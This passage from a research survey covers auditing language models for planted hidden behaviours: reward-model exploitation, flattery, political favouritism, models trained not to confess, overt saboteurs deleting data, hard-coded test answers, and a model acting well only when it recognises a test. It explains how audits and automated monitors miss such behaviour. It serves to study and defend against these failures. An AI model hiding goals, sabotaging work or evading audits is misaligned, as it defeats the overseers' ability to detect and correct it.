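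This result is weak evidence about black-box audits in general. If exactly one of four equally capable teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the black-box team. The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and the training data, so their success does not show which of the two they needed.

### What the sparse autoencoders contributed

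With a sparse autoencoder, an auditor can list the features that are active just before the model answers, then read the texts that activate each one most strongly. In the audit by Marks and colleagues, the autoencoder's own training data included the invented documents, so an auditor who examined a feature for reward-model errors could directly find the documents describing those errors.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes the same test with AI agents instead of human teams. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to finding it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model and failed with one whose training data lacked the invented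 documents. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the data.

A simpler search of the training data can do the same job. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some agents a tool that searched only the early training data, where the documents were. These agents often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search data from later stages did worse, because they expected the problem to come from those stages and mostly looked there. A data search therefore depends on guessing what to look for and where. A list of features could, in principle, suggest a query to an auditor who had not thought of one.

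An auditor who has the model but not its training data needs a different tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one from two language models. One describes the audited model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. In this case, they trained the pair only on ordinary text, rewarding accurate reconstructions. Agents with this tool could find the objective without the audited model's training data. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text did not reliably help, because their features represented individual errors, such as chocolate in recipes, rather than the idea that connected them.

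The new tool's descriptions sometimes include false details, and those from a version that read a later layer of the model did not mention reward models.

In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues found a more promising feature in an ordinary autoencoder. It was active when the model quoted a country's population unnecessarily, added needless decimal places or recommended films, all of which exploited planted errors. But in the original Llama model it responded mainly to scientific and technical text, so an auditor who didn't know about the errors might have ignored it. The team did not run a blind audit to test this.

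Black-box methods did badly on the replication. Two unusual ways of prompting had led Marks and colleagues' model to reveal information about the errors 1.2% and 11.4% of the time, but the replicated model almost never did.

### AuditBench

A single model cannot show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for *AuditBench* by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

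Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The rest learned it from 40,000 documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained all the models not to admit their behaviour, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the other half. They report that without this training, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations in response to about 9%. The stronger method reduced both figures to 2% or less.

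The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool, but it never had the training data. The team ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool. At the end of each audit, the agent listed ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. This scoring is lenient, because nine of the ten guesses can be wrong and a developer who received the list would still have to work out which one was right.

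| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, chosen by the agent | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6–58.0% |
| Reports from another automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

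The best result, 58.0%, is an average of very different figures. The tool that achieved it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since the four groups were the same size, its average on the other two must have been only about 31%:

(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) ÷ 2 = 31.4.

This tool prompts the model to continue plain text, which is close to how the document-trained models learned their behaviours. It may be much less useful for finding behaviours learned in other ways.

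White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On these models, the average success rate was 46.9% with the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made little difference on models trained on demonstrations and given the same weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

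These figures depend on the quality of the tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved steering tool that raised success on the document-trained models from 35–39% with the original honesty steering to 83–91%, about as good as the best black-box tool on the same models. The test did not cover the models trained on demonstrations, which are harder to audit.

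### Evidence that agents did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by asking a language model whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools produced good evidence but still didn't help the agent, which the team calls the *tool-to-agent gap*.

In some cases the agent hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the audits where it could ask the model to continue plain text, it never did. The agent succeeded only about 15% of the time with the basic tool on behaviours it reliably found with the version that has a second model. Much of the improvement in the table may therefore come from making the agent try more prompts.

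Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated these false confessions. Agents that read another auditor's reports tested the model themselves only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their tests to check ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours.

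The agent also had to interpret the evidence. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that produced the right answers only for the known test cases. One of its active features represented the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a similar difficulty with X-rays, because clustering groups images without describing what they share.

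The tools sometimes gave the auditing agent clear enough evidence to identify the hidden behaviour. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, but in 8 when it had a list of active features, several of them about AI governance. It found the behaviour in 14 audits with another white-box tool, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools that used varied prompts. For the model that praised Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. With a black-box tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had been trained. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the model treated Anthropic employees.

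### Why the two tests favour different kinds of access

Only the black-box team failed in the test by Marks and colleagues, whereas the best tools in AuditBench were black-box. The tests differed in several ways that affect the comparison, so the results do not contradict each other.

Unlike the successful teams in the first test, the agents in AuditBench could not search the training data. AuditBench therefore compares black-box tools against access to a model's internals without the training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) also found training data valuable. Their auditors found nothing with black-box methods until they knew whom the model favoured, but a check of the training data identified planted examples.

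The auditors also differed. A human researcher may notice the significance of a feature that a small language model overlooks, so the tool-to-agent gap could be narrower for people or for stronger agents. But agents can repeat an audit hundreds of times, so AuditBench's results are much more precise than those four teams could provide.

The tests also defined success differently. In AuditBench, the agent only had to describe what the model did, which a black-box tool can reveal by finding the right prompt. In the first test, the auditors had to discover why the model kept adding chocolate to recipes, and many different objectives could produce that behaviour. Access to the model's internals or training data is likely to matter more for discovering the reason.

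Neither test included an output audit in the strict sense of scoring answers on ordinary test data. The black-box auditors chose their prompts to expose a suspected behaviour, and some of their tools required more control over the model than an ordinary chat service provides. An output audit might detect constant flattery, but it would probably miss favouritism towards Anthropic researchers unless such researchers happened to appear in the test data. AuditBench therefore shows that well-chosen inputs can reveal a good deal without access to a model's internals, but not that an ordinary benchmark score would reveal the same behaviours.

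### An audit of overt saboteurs

Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on models that did not try to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work done for Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

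The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32. This is a good result for a single audit by one person, but it does not give a reliable error rate.

The automated agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent nearly always noted the sabotage when summarising individual conversations, but lost that information when it combined thousands of them. In a hypothetical example, if 20 out of 2,000 conversations scored 9 for misbehaviour instead of 2, the average would rise by only 0.07. Hidden stratification is a similar problem, in which good performance on most patients conceals failures in a small group. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest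 scores.

The harmless models made the task harder because they also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. But the saboteurs sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made the task easier than intended. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. No single conversation would be incriminating, so an auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across different kinds of task. A model that recognised the audit as a test might also behave well until it was released.

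### Planted biases in clinical models

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases that resemble the demographic shortcuts suspected in medical imaging. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour one of three kinds of answer to multiple-choice medical questions: rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, aggressive treatment if the patient was young, or a low dose if the patient was Asian.

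To check that a model used the attribute, they compared how often it chose the biased answer when the question mentioned the attribute and after they removed it. The edited question is a counterfactual input, which is much easier to make in text than in an X-ray. They kept the models that often gave the biased answer to the original question but rarely did after the attribute was removed.

An AI agent then audited 163 models, three times each. It began each audit with ten of the model's answers that showed the bias, a considerable advantage over an auditor with no examples. It could question the model further and use white-box tools. A separate language model scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

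The agent was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. All three white-box tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty lowered the average score for age by 0.21. Black-box audits did better on models that more often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). However, the models in the *Mirage* study rarely mentioned that they were relying on a question's wording. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore help an audit, but auditors cannot assume that it states the real cause of the model's behaviour.

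#### How the training affects the audit

Wang and colleagues also found that the way researchers plant a behaviour can affect what an audit finds. In an earlier set of model organisms, some models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no explanation when asked for one. An auditor who learned nothing from such a model might blame the questioning method, when the real cause was that training had damaged the model's ability to answer.

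They reduced this damage by mixing each biased model's weights with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × biased weights.

In one model with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before and moved medical accuracy back towards the original model's. The bias became too weak for the experiment only when q was 0.6 or lower.

Less damaged models were sometimes easier to audit and sometimes harder. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy revealed more about the bias in their reasoning and through a white-box tool. Among models with the gender bias, those better at ordinary conversation revealed less through the same tool. These are correlations between models that also differed in other ways, but they are a reason to test an auditing method on models trained in several ways.

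### Behaviours that nobody planted

The main limit of all these tests is that a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one a model has learned by accident. It may be easier because training on a narrow set of examples can leave an obvious trace in the model's internals, and because the auditors know there is something to find. It may be harder because researchers often train the model not to reveal it, whereas a pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains has had no such training.

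Some accidental behaviours are obvious to anyone who reads the output. While checking AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. An automated search found this in 20.3% of the sampled audit transcripts. The cause was a mistake in one part of the training data, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The team corrected the data and retrained the models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' white-box tool helped them trace this to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Subtler accidents may go unnoticed, so these cases are weak evidence of how many an audit would miss.

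Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a method on both planted and accidental behaviours. They trained each model briefly on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small fraction of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily under this restriction. They measured

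recovered share = strength of behaviour after training a fraction of the weights ÷ strength after training all of them.

The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours. The team then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the weights trainable, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large-scale search had failed to provoke in the model.

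An auditor can use this method without knowing which prompts trigger the behaviour, but must suspect the behaviour itself. Kane and colleagues knew from the earlier search that Qwen had the behaviour. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.
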